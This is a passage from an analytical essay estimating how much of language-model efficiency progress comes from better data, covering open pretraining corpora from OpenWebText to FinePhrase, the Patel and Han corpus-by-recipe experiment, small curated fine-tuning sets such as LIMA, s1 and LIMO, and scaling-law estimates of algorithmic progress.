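Large developers rarely release their training data, so outsiders can follow the history of data work only through open datasets. These datasets are useful evidence because researchers can train the same model on a corpus from 2019 and on one from 2025 and compare the results directly.

| Corpus | Year | Size (tokens) | Source | New idea |
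|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 2019 | 9 billion | Pages linked from Reddit | Readers' votes as a quality filter |
| C4 | 2019 | about 160 billion | One Common Crawl snapshot | Simple rules applied to a general crawl |
| The Pile | 2020 | about 300 billion | 22 collections | Mixing papers, code and books with web text |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 5 trillion | Common Crawl | Web text alone, with heavy deduplication |
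| FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | 1.3 trillion | Common Crawl | A language model's ratings of educational value |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 3.8 trillion | Common Crawl | A classifier chosen through training runs |
| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | 6.3 trillion | Common Crawl and rewrites of it | Several classifiers, plus rephrasing |
| UltraFineWeb | 2025 | about 1.1 trillion | FineWeb and a Chinese counterpart | Short training runs to check the classifier's examples |
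| Common Pile | 2025 | 8 terabytes of text | Public domain and openly licensed works | Permission to use all of the text |
| FinePDFs | 2025 | about 3 trillion | PDF files found by web crawls | Documents that web pipelines had skipped |
| Dolma 3 | 2025 | about 6 trillion | Web, scientific PDFs, code | Shares of each source fitted on small models |
| SYNTH | 2025 | 80 billion | Mainly Wikipedia articles | Almost entirely synthetic text |
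| FinePhrase | 2026 | 486 billion | FineWeb pages | Rewriting with a very small generator |

Nemotron-CC is 700 times as large as OpenWebText, but most of the corpora released between them come from the same public crawl. Developers changed how they chose which pages to keep, relying first on Reddit users, then on handwritten rules, and then on classifiers. Since 2024, they have also increasingly rewritten the pages.

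Some later corpora were built for purposes other than saving compute. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models trained on openly licensed text were competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, given similar compute. The achievement was to compete with these 2023 models without using unlicensed text, and a plot of efficiency by year would show the Common Pile as a decline.

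### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used open corpora to separate progress in data from progress in model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in optimizer, initialization, normalization and positional encoding. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

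Patel and Han then trained combinations of the two, at budgets from 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP. All models used the same tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), so no recipe could gain from a better tokenizer. They tuned the learning rate at a few anchor points instead of separately for every combination. They scored the models on OLMES, which averages ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. To reduce noise, they trained several copies with different random seeds.

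The runs were very small. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 1e19 FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens.

| What changes from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

Patel had expected something like this. Before the experiment, he argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* that data is the real driver of progress. One of his reasons was that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. He reasoned that rivals can query a public model to copy its data but not its training tricks.

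### What share came from data

Patel and Han summarize the result by saying that data gave 3.24 times more efficiency gains than recipes. That number is the ratio of two multipliers, 12.0 and 3.7, and is easy to misread as a share. Multipliers compound, so their ratio depends on the length of the period. If both rates held for another six years, the data multiplier would reach 144 and the recipe multiplier 13.7. Their ratio would then be 10.5, even though the relative contributions of data and recipes had not changed.

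Comparing logarithms avoids the problem. A multiplier of 12.0 is about 3.6 doublings of efficiency and a multiplier of 3.7 is about 1.9. Data therefore supplied about 65% of the doublings, a smaller majority than "3.24 times more" suggests.

The joint gain is harder to explain because it is smaller than the separate gains imply. If the two improvements were independent, combining the 2025 recipe with the 2025 corpus should give a multiplier of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44, but the measured rate of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15. Yet Patel and Han also report that the gains hardly interact, because the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explains 88% of the variance in scores.

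Both can be true because adding up scores compares models at equal compute, while a multiplier compares compute at equal scores. In an invented example, new data adds 5.4 points at 1e19 FLOP, a new recipe adds 2.8, and the two together add exactly 8.2. Suppose a model with only one of the improvements gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and a model with both gains 7. To find the multipliers, follow each curve back down to the old model's score:

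- new data: 10^(5.4/5) ≈ 12
- new recipe: 10^(2.8/5) ≈ 3.6
- both: 10^(8.2/7) ≈ 15

Even though the scores add perfectly, the combined compute multiplier is smaller than the product of the separate multipliers, because on a steeper curve a smaller cut in compute brings the score back to its old level. The best combination could plausibly have a steeper curve, since every model is close to guessing with very little compute and one that ends up far ahead must improve faster as compute increases. Noise may also contribute. The 88% describes the whole grid, but the joint gain depends on only a few of its cells.

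When gains overlap like this, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are counted. A proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers raise money for projects, would test old and new data with both old and new algorithms, then apply a Shapley decomposition, which averages over the possible orders. The same method works on Patel and Han's totals, assuming the multipliers for changing only the corpus and only the recipe are both gains over the 2019 pair. Changing the corpus first gives a gain of 12.0x, and changing the recipe then multiplies that by 1.25. Changing the recipe first gives 3.7x, and changing the corpus then multiplies that by 4.1. Averaging the logarithms across the two orders assigns factors of about 7.0 to data and 2.2 to recipes, for a total of about 15x. Data's share of the gain is 72% on a log scale.

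So the share is roughly two thirds to three quarters for these models on these tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several times a year, possibly ten times or more, but warns that such figures are very uncertain. Even a factor of 3 a year would compound to 729 over six years, whereas Patel and Han measured a factor of 15. Either progress in general has been slower than Epoch AI believes, or most of it doesn't show up when small models train on public data with public recipes. In the second case, the experiment is little evidence of how the missing progress divides.

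### Results that run the wrong way

In two of the results, a newer dataset or recipe scored below an older one. The Pile scored below OpenWebText, and at the largest budget the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the GPT-2 recipe, though the GPT-NeoX recipe had lower loss on held-out web text.

Noise probably doesn't fully explain the Pile's poor result. Its default mixture contains little broad web text, and DoReMi's large compute saving on it came mostly from raising the share of its web crawl. When research papers and code make up much of the training data, a model with under 300 million parameters will learn less of what easy questions about science and everyday life require. The Pile was designed for variety, which helps on tests that OLMES doesn't include.

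Corpora since 2023 have the opposite advantage. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* compares Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably retains far more information about obscure forum posts from 2008. Millidge thinks nobody should care about that, and for most purposes he is right. Part of the 12.0 therefore reflects a change in what developers want a model to learn, as well as better ways of teaching it. In the Apple study, which used a single pool of text, the multiplier over no filtering also depended on what was tested, ranging from 1.8 to 10.4 across benchmarks.

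Loss on held-out text would have provided a second measure. Patel and Han rule out comparing models by loss on a fixed dataset because the training data varies. This seems too strict, since loss on text from outside the training corpora is still usable, though it favors corpora that resemble that text. One reader of the article asked for such a comparison. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company has for years tracked its models by how well they predict a held-out dataset, whatever they trained on.

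The choice of measure could considerably affect the split. A forum comment titled *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* suggests that better data is especially likely to improve scores on practical tasks, and that experiments based on validation loss may miss part of the benefit. If so, the measure Patel and Han chose favors data.

### What small runs leave out

Patel and Han acknowledge their experiment's limits and don't conclude that six years of model research mattered little. They think that research was valuable mainly because it made large runs possible. As models, context lengths and clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes very slow. Much of the work on stability, attention and low-level software removed these obstacles. None of them arises at 1e19 FLOP, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of solving them.

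Other recipe changes do save compute, but mainly at larger scales. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. In this example, the design gives a compute multiplier of 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP and 4 at 1e25, so a test at 1e19 would show almost no gain. OLMo-2, the last recipe in the series, doesn't use the design anyway.

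Limited tuning probably also puts recipes at a disadvantage. Their developers chose the settings for much larger models, and settings that suit a model with 7 billion parameters may not suit one with 300 million.

Patel and Han expect the bias to go the other way for data, because small models gain more from clean text than large ones, which can tolerate low-quality text. Mohri and colleagues also found this. Patel and Han add that over-trained frontier runs would repeat a strictly filtered corpus dozens of times, and Fang and colleagues found that repetition harms training on better datasets at least as much as training on others.

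These biases all inflate data's share, but two omissions lower it. The experiment includes no synthetic data, the source of several of the largest recent gains. It also doesn't capture the benefit of newer corpora being larger, because OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough for a compute-optimal run of up to about 2.4e19 FLOP, just above the largest budget tested. At 1e22 FLOP, a compute-optimal run would go through OpenWebText about 20 times, while FineWeb-Edu would still supply fresh text. Once runs have to repeat OpenWebText, the gap between 2019 and 2025 data would partly reflect how much text people had collected, and it would keep widening with compute.

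The net effect at frontier scale is unknown, since the largest runs there use about 50 million times as much compute as the largest run in the experiment. I think 65% may be too high for model quality with a fixed, ample supply of text, and too low once the old corpora run out.

### Comparisons at larger scales

Nobody seems to have repeated the full grid. The Manifund proposal would come close by using one recipe to train a model on a dataset from each year between 2014 and 2026, but it reports no results.

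Two partial checks exist at larger budgets. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia runs that each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using about 4.8e22 FLOP. On an average of ten tasks, FineWeb-Edu scored 53.2, DCLM scored 57.0 and the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC scored 60.1. This seven-point spread is larger than the gain from the paper's own architectural change, which adds small layers called Canon layers. The paper concludes that anyone comparing architectures has to hold the data fixed. The runs also show that differences between corpora are still large at nearly 5,000 times Patel and Han's top budget. However, a single architectural change can't represent six years of recipe work, and the spread is measured in points, so it doesn't yield a compute multiplier.

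The other check seems to show a smaller gain from data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claimed tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline, but they read the same study as placing most historical web datasets within a factor of 3 of one another, at budgets between 1e20 and 1e22 FLOP. That range seems too narrow for a twelvefold gain over six years, but both can be true if most of the older corpora were about equally good and one or two recent ones were much better.

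### Whether the yearly steps are shrinking

DataComp-LM's scores suggest that open pretraining datasets improved faster after RefinedWeb. At 6.9 billion parameters, RefinedWeb scored 2.7 points higher than C4, a gain equivalent to using about twice as much compute. That improvement took almost four years. The improvement from RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline was equivalent to using 4 to 6 times as much compute and took one year.

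Together these two steps come to between 8 and 12, which is close to Patel and Han's total even though the baseline, scale and tests all differ. That agreement is encouraging, but the average of 1.51 a year seems to describe progress poorly. The rate was about 1.2 a year until 2023, then jumped when developers began training classifiers on examples of helpful answers or on a language model's ratings.

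Since 2024 the gains from selecting among existing pages have been smaller. Reflection AI's classifier has a multiplier of 1.35 over DCLM's, and the Apple method's multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was 1.2 to 1.6 when it targeted benchmarks other than those used for scoring. Rewriting pages has done better, with a multiplier of about 1.5 to 3 over well-filtered text. Gains from selection therefore seem to be shrinking, and if the yearly total has not fallen, that is because developers moved on to rewriting. There are too few data points to call this a trend. A forecaster using the same kind of record in early 2023 would have extrapolated a multiplier of 1.2 a year and missed the largest jump in the record.

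A better reason to expect diminishing gains from selection is that the stock of text hardly grows. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web data grows 1.03 times a year and pretraining compute 4 times a year. Over six years, that is about 20% more text and 4,000 times more compute. Patel and Han also argue that a fixed set of data can only be curated so far. They say pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data failed to extend the supply, though they have no particular reason to think it will fail.

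### Why one corpus a year is a weak series

No single dataset can represent 2024 in a series with one entry a year. FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC all appeared within about six months that year, and they span the full seven-point range in Nvidia's runs. In DataComp-LM's tests, DCLM-Baseline had a multiplier of at least 2 over FineWeb-Edu.

An error of that size at either end of the series would noticeably change the result. If a different choice of corpus halved the data multiplier from 12 to 6, the yearly rate would fall from 1.51 to 1.35 and data's share of the doublings from 65% to 58%. If the choice doubled the multiplier to 24, the rate would rise to 1.70 and the share to 71%. Starting from the Pile instead of OpenWebText would have raised the gain, because the Pile did worse.

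The recipes have the same weakness. OLMo-2 uses AdamW, a long-established optimizer. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* estimates that Muon, a newer optimizer, gives a gain of about a factor of 2. This is only one commenter's estimate, and Kaddour and colleagues showed that the gains claimed for optimizers often shrink under fair testing. If the estimate were right and held for these small models, a 2025 recipe with Muon would have a multiplier of about 7.4, and data's share would drop to 55%.

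The same comment gives an example of how far public corpora can lag behind private ones. It compares three families of models on HellaSwag, each trained with a fixed recipe at several sizes, and finds compute multipliers above 10 between them. Gopher, which DeepMind trained on private data in 2021, outperforms families from 2023, including Cerebras-GPT, which was trained on the Pile. HellaSwag scores depend heavily on the choice of training text, and the recipes also differ, so the factor of 10 doesn't measure the effect of data alone. Still, a dataset's release date only shows when the public got it, and some developers may have had data as good years earlier.

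Recent figures from OpenAI make it riskier to extend the open series to the frontier. The company published the loss of 13 base models on held-out text from its own codebase, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The figures don't show how much of the change came from data, training recipes or larger training budgets. The open series ends in 2025, before the acceleration, so it contains no sign of it.

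## Small curated datasets in fine-tuning and reasoning training

A language model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may write another one. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on example prompts paired with good answers. Usually only the answer tokens count toward the loss.

Since 2023, several research groups have reported that training on about a thousand carefully chosen examples can match training on tens or hundreds of thousands. Taken at face value, these results would mean a larger saving than any filter or data mixture has produced.

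### LIMA

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum, and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 answers themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but all the answers read like those of a helpful assistant. For instance, the team kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of moderate length and dropped any written in the first person.

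Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 examples.

The Alpaca comparison varies both the quality and the number of examples, so it can't show that a thousand is enough. A smaller experiment tested these separately. With the number of Stack Exchange examples fixed at 2,000, filtering for quality and style raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding examples without adding variety brought sharply diminishing returns.

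Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Their test favors the hypothesis because people comparing two answers to an everyday question respond strongly to style. It did not show whether a thousand examples could also improve performance on hard problems with definite answers.

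### s1 and LIMO

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working, called a trace, before they answer. OpenAI popularized the approach with o1 in 2024 and said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning. Early in 2025, two papers reported that supervised fine-tuning on only about a thousand examples could produce similar behavior. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had already been instruction-tuned, whereas LIMA started from a model with no earlier fine-tuning.

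For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics competitions, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace and answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly chose a subject at random and drew a question from it, favoring questions with long traces. The final set had 1,000 questions in 50 subjects, including 384 taken without further filtering from sources they trusted.

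In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger reasoning models solved too often, and balanced the rest by topic. For the 817 problems left, they gathered solutions from people and several models, including DeepSeek-R1, a leading open reasoning model at the time. They kept solutions with correct answers, studied what the best ones had in common, and selected for clear structure and frequent checking of intermediate steps.

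The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after fine-tuning. AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Test | Base model, tested for s1 | s1 | Base model, tested for LIMO | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| MATH500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 79.4 | 94.8 |
| GPQA | 49.0 | 56.6 | 48.0 | 66.7 |

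The same base model scores ten points lower on AIME 2024 in LIMO's tests than in s1's. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so ten points is three problems, and the two papers tested differently. In s1, the model answered each problem once, while LIMO averaged 16 attempts with some randomness. The gains of 23 and 41 points are too large for these differences to explain, but they might explain the gap between s1 and LIMO.

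Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's AIME score further, to 56.7%, with a technique they call budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software suppresses the stop marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. This gain comes from extra computation when the model answers, so it isn't evidence about the data.

The best evidence that a thousand examples are enough is s1's comparison of its selected thousand with the full collection of 59,000. Training on the full collection gave 53.3% on AIME, 92.8% on MATH500 and 58.1% on GPQA, while training on the selected thousand gave 50.0%, 93.0% and 57.6%. The AIME difference is a single problem, and its confidence interval runs from 13 points in favor of the small set to 20 points in favor of the full one. Training on a thousand examples chosen at random gave 36.7% on AIME and 90.6% on MATH500,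 so selection appears to help when the set has to be small.

LIMO's claim to need only 1% of the usual data is based on weaker comparisons. Fine-tuning the same base model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions, lowered its average score over ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%, while LIMO's examples raised it to 72.8%. Because the NuminaMath examples made the model worse, this comparison is a poor measure of how many good examples the model needs.

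### The compute saved by using fewer examples

The thousand s1 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and training made five passes through them:

6 × 32 billion × 4.7 million × 5 ≈ 4.5e18 FLOP

Muennighoff and colleagues say such models are pretrained on trillions of tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, pretraining on each trillion tokens takes about 1.9e23 FLOP, more than 40,000 times as much as the fine-tuning.

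Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. At the same rate, that is about 2.5e20 FLOP, still only 0.13% of the compute for one trillion tokens of pretraining. If fine-tuning on the larger set makes up a share s of a project's compute, and a smaller set cuts it by a factor of k, then

overall multiplier = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With s at 0.13% and k at 56, the multiplier is 1.0013. With ten trillion tokens of pretraining, it falls to 1.00013. At $2 per GPU-hour, the smaller set saves less than $800.

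Even that overstates the saving, because Gemini had to write all 59,000 traces before the researchers could choose among them. Both Qwen models also attempted more than 51,000 questions to identify the easy ones. If each attempt took 1,000 tokens, this step used about 4e18 FLOP, nearly as much as the final fine-tuning.

Small datasets have practical advantages. A few people can write or check a thousand examples by hand, and a university group can afford seven GPU-hours. But the saving is negligible compared with a developer's total budget, whether the dataset shrinks fiftyfold or a thousandfold.

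### How much pretraining the fine-tuning replaces

A more useful multiplier measures how much more pretraining the base model would have needed to reach the same score without the fine-tuning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) used published benchmark results to estimate this multiplier for 14 techniques that developers apply after pretraining. Most had a multiplier above 5 and many were above 20, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated the same multiplier for early reasoning models.

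| What the fine-tuning used | Multiplier | Compute relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully cleaned science and mathematics papers (Minerva) | about 5 on easier tests, over 67 on the hardest | 10% |
| Explanations written by stronger models (Orca) | about 10 | 2.5% |
| The model's own coding solutions, checked by running them | over 22 | 0.04% |
| Human demonstrations and ratings (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% |
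| Reasoning training (o1 and similar models) | about 10, with a range of 1 to 100 | probably under 20% |

Many of the 2023 figures are lower bounds that come from comparing two existing models. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat a 540-billion-parameter version of its base model that had no such fine-tuning. The larger model took 67 times as much compute to train, so the multiplier on that test is above 67. Davidson and colleagues tried to replace this bound with an exact figure by fitting a straight line, but they got 1,700, which they considered implausible.

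The developers of these methods also chose the benchmarks, and may have picked ones that showed large gains. InstructGPT's multiplier of 3,900 is based on how often people preferred its answers, which is exactly what its training optimized. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high multiplier can simply mean that more pretraining does little to improve scores on a given test. For example, s1's base model generally matches or beats a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family on mathematics, according to Muennighoff and colleagues. A curve through those two models would be flat, so no amount of scaling would reach s1's score, and the multiplier would be infinite.

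Epoch AI fitted a curve that predicts the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models from their pretraining compute, and used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude gave a similar central estimate, assuming the newer version is the older one with added reasoning training.

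About half of Claude's gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from letting the model reason for longer, which multiplied its output by 10 to 20. If the total multiplier is 10, training accounts for a factor of about 3. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. They rest on few data points and on guesses about which models share a base model, and the curve doesn't account for other improvements from the same period. The estimates also cover reasoning training as a whole, including reinforcement learning, so they don't isolate the benefit of well-chosen examples.

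### Drawing out abilities or teaching new ones

The leading explanation for the success of small sets is elicitation, the idea that fine-tuning draws out abilities the base model already has. Ye and colleagues offer the most direct evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size and architecture, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, while the newer model scored 57.1% and 94.8%. Alibaba had greatly improved the mathematics and code in its pretraining data between the two versions. The models' earlier fine-tuning may also have differed, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit credited to the 817 examples came from better data earlier in training.

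Modern base models are trained on a great deal of reasoning text. Ye and colleagues report that Llama 3's training included 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, about twice the 1.8 trillion they give for all of Llama 2's training text. Developers also add such material in mid-training, before fine-tuning.

The s1 examples seem to teach a model how to work through a problem, including when to stop, rather than mathematics itself. A grading model judged only 53.6% of their answers correct, yet training on them nearly doubled the AIME score. If the examples taught mathematics, so many errors should have done more harm. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut training examples off at 4,096 tokens, 74% lost their endings. The resulting model wrote about 20,700 tokens per AIME problem instead of 7,000, and scored 30% instead of 50%.

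The examples still have to show good reasoning. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels of quality, and training on the best level gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst. Problem difficulty mattered about as much. Training on 500 past AIME problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave a score of 51.5%, about 16 points higher than training on 500 easy problems. That is within two problems of LIMO's full result, so past exam problems and a strong teacher model give most of the gain without LIMO's elaborate selection.

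The teacher's contribution makes it harder to attribute the gains to elicitation alone. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's for the same questions. Without budget forcing, the score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. DeepSeek had trained R1 by reinforcement learning on a very large number of samples, and the seven GPU-hours of fine-tuning exclude that compute. As with other forms of distillation, a frontier developer would have no stronger model to copy.

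Contamination is another possible explanation. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training questions that shared eight-word sequences with the tests. Ye and colleagues added recent Chinese exams to their evaluation, and the score on one rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. Neither precaution rules out the possibility that the base model's pretraining text contained test questions.

Scores on newer exams are a partial check for the effect of leaked problems. In one set of comparisons, the original s1 scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 and 26.7% on AIME 2025, while LIMO fell from 56.3% to 44.6%. The version of s1 trained on DeepSeek's traces fell only from 56.7% to 50.0%. It has the same base model and training questions as the original, so leaked problems can't easily explain why the original fell much more. Each exam has 30 problems, so chance could account for part of the original's larger drop.

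*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the claim that a thousand examples reveal reasoning already latent in the pretrained model, and argues for moving compute from training to search. But it relies on the same s1 model, so it adds no independent evidence that the reasoning was already there.

### When more examples help

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on successive versions of their reasoning dataset. They found that examples beyond the first thousand still helped, so a thousand were not enough to draw out everything the model could do.

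| Training examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| 114,000 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| about 1 million | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| 1.2 million | 53.3 | 53.7 |

These scores don't isolate the effect of quantity, because the questions and methods changed between versions. The last version scored nearly 15 points higher on AIME with only 20% more examples, so most of that gain must have come from a better recipe, including a new teacher model. But Guha and colleagues report significant gains from enlarging the dataset by sampling up to 16 answers per question. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on their dataset outperformed the same model fine-tuned on either LIMO or the improved s1 set.

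The evidence is less clear at 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of that size on 800,000 examples. In the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, it scored 49.6% on AIME 2025, almost the same as the 50.0% from fine-tuning on a thousand DeepSeek traces. On AIME 2024, however, they list DeepSeek's model at 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another, so differences in testing can change scores as much as dataset size does. A larger base model may also have more ability for fine-tuning to draw out, which would explain why small sets do better at this size.

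Limiting fine-tuning to a thousand examples saves little compute relative to pretraining. If 1.2 million examples were as long as those in s1, they would contain 5.6 billion tokens, and one training pass over them would take about 0.6% as much compute as pretraining on a trillion tokens.

Selection still matters in large datasets. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, using 31,600 examples for each strategy. The average mathematics score was 58.8% with the best source of mathematics questions and 38.6% with a weak one. Filtering for difficult questions or long answers helped, in line with s1. But using one or two of the best sources worked better than mixing 8 or 16, which is evidence against pursuing diversity for its own sake. None of the methods for removing wrong answers gave a significant gain. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though it scored lower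 on the target tests.

Automated selection also becomes harder as the pool grows. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used several methods to choose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from one of 5.8 million. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection. The table shows average scores.

| Selection method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
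|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Text the model finds hardest to predict | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Text of middling predictability | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD (how little the question helps predict the answer) | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity, using the NV embedding model | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity, using the GTR embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

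The three methods based on predictability did worse than random choice with either pool, and all three fell further behind with the larger one. Choosing 10,000 examples keeps the top 5% of a pool of 200,000 but the top 0.2% of a pool of 5.8 million. Such a strict cutoff probably magnifies any flaw in the score, as Gao found for web filters.

RDS+ improved with the larger pool. It runs the model to be fine-tuned on every example and compares the model's internal representations with those for a few sample questions from the target task. When choosing hundreds of thousands to millions of examples, it beat random selection by about two points on average while using less total compute. This extends Yin and Rush's finding that selection has to use little compute relative to training. Like benchmark-targeted filters in pretraining, RDS+ selects data for known tasks, so its advantage may be smaller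 on others.

The scores on individual tasks fit the idea that fine-tuning changes behavior more than knowledge. With the large pool, scores across all methods ranged from 41.9% to 47.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and from 2.5% to 53.5% on AlpacaEval, a test of the quality of chat answers.

### Reinforcement learning and training environments

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model writes its own solutions, so the developer supplies only the problems and the check. *LIMR* (2025) reports that training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523 on several mathematics benchmarks. It also suggests that reinforcement learning with such selection can be particularly effective for smaller models with limited data.

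Reinforcement learning compute depends on the number and length of the model's attempts, and the model can attempt each problem many times, so using a sixth of the problems may not cut compute by five sixths. But reinforcement learning takes a much larger share of a project's compute than fine-tuning on a thousand examples, so a saving there would matter more. If reinforcement learning adds 20% to pretraining compute, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for early reasoning models, cutting its compute sixfold gives an overall multiplier of 1.16. If it uses as much compute as pretraining, the same cut gives 1.7.

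Developers now also buy or build training environments, which combine a task with the tools for attempting it and a way to score the result. A coding environment might contain a faulty program and tests that the repaired version must pass. Choosing environments is a form of data curation, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have billions of dollars in data-related costs, including environments. It also says that public information on post-training compute is too limited to estimate a trend in efficiency, so the return on this spending is unknown.

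The gains from such environments probably depend on how easily software can check an answer. Epoch AI found some improvement from reasoning on about 90% of the benchmarks it compared, with much larger gains in mathematics and programming than in tasks such as creative writing. Most benchmarks have definite answers, so the 90% figure may overstate how widely reasoning helps.

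## What the historical record says about the share of progress due to data

Controlled experiments compare datasets only at budgets that researchers can afford. Another approach is to look at models trained over the past decade, estimate how much less compute the newer ones needed for the same result, and divide the reduction among its causes. Nearly every estimate of the total reduction is large, but the historical record doesn't directly show how much of it came from data.

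### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. Each had a score on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older standard text. They started from a common scaling law, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

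E is the floor, and the other letters are fitted constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that research makes each parameter and each token more useful every year, and replaced N and D with effective quantities:

N_eff = N × e^(a × years)

D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

The rates a and b capture how much lower the loss is for newer models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

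The preferred fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), often rounded to 3. Ho and colleagues extrapolate this to a 22,000-fold gain, approximately, between 2014 and 2023, but warn that they never directly observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues attributed 16.8% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3 to more efficient use of data, 2.1% to more efficient use of parameters, and the rest to larger models and datasets. Data use is more efficient here if a newer model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Cleaner text would have that effect, but so would an architecture that learns more from the same text. Ho and colleagues say their method can't separate the two, so the rate they estimate for tokens isn't data's share of progress. Anson Ho, the study's first author, later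 wrote in an essay for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the balance between tokens and parameters.

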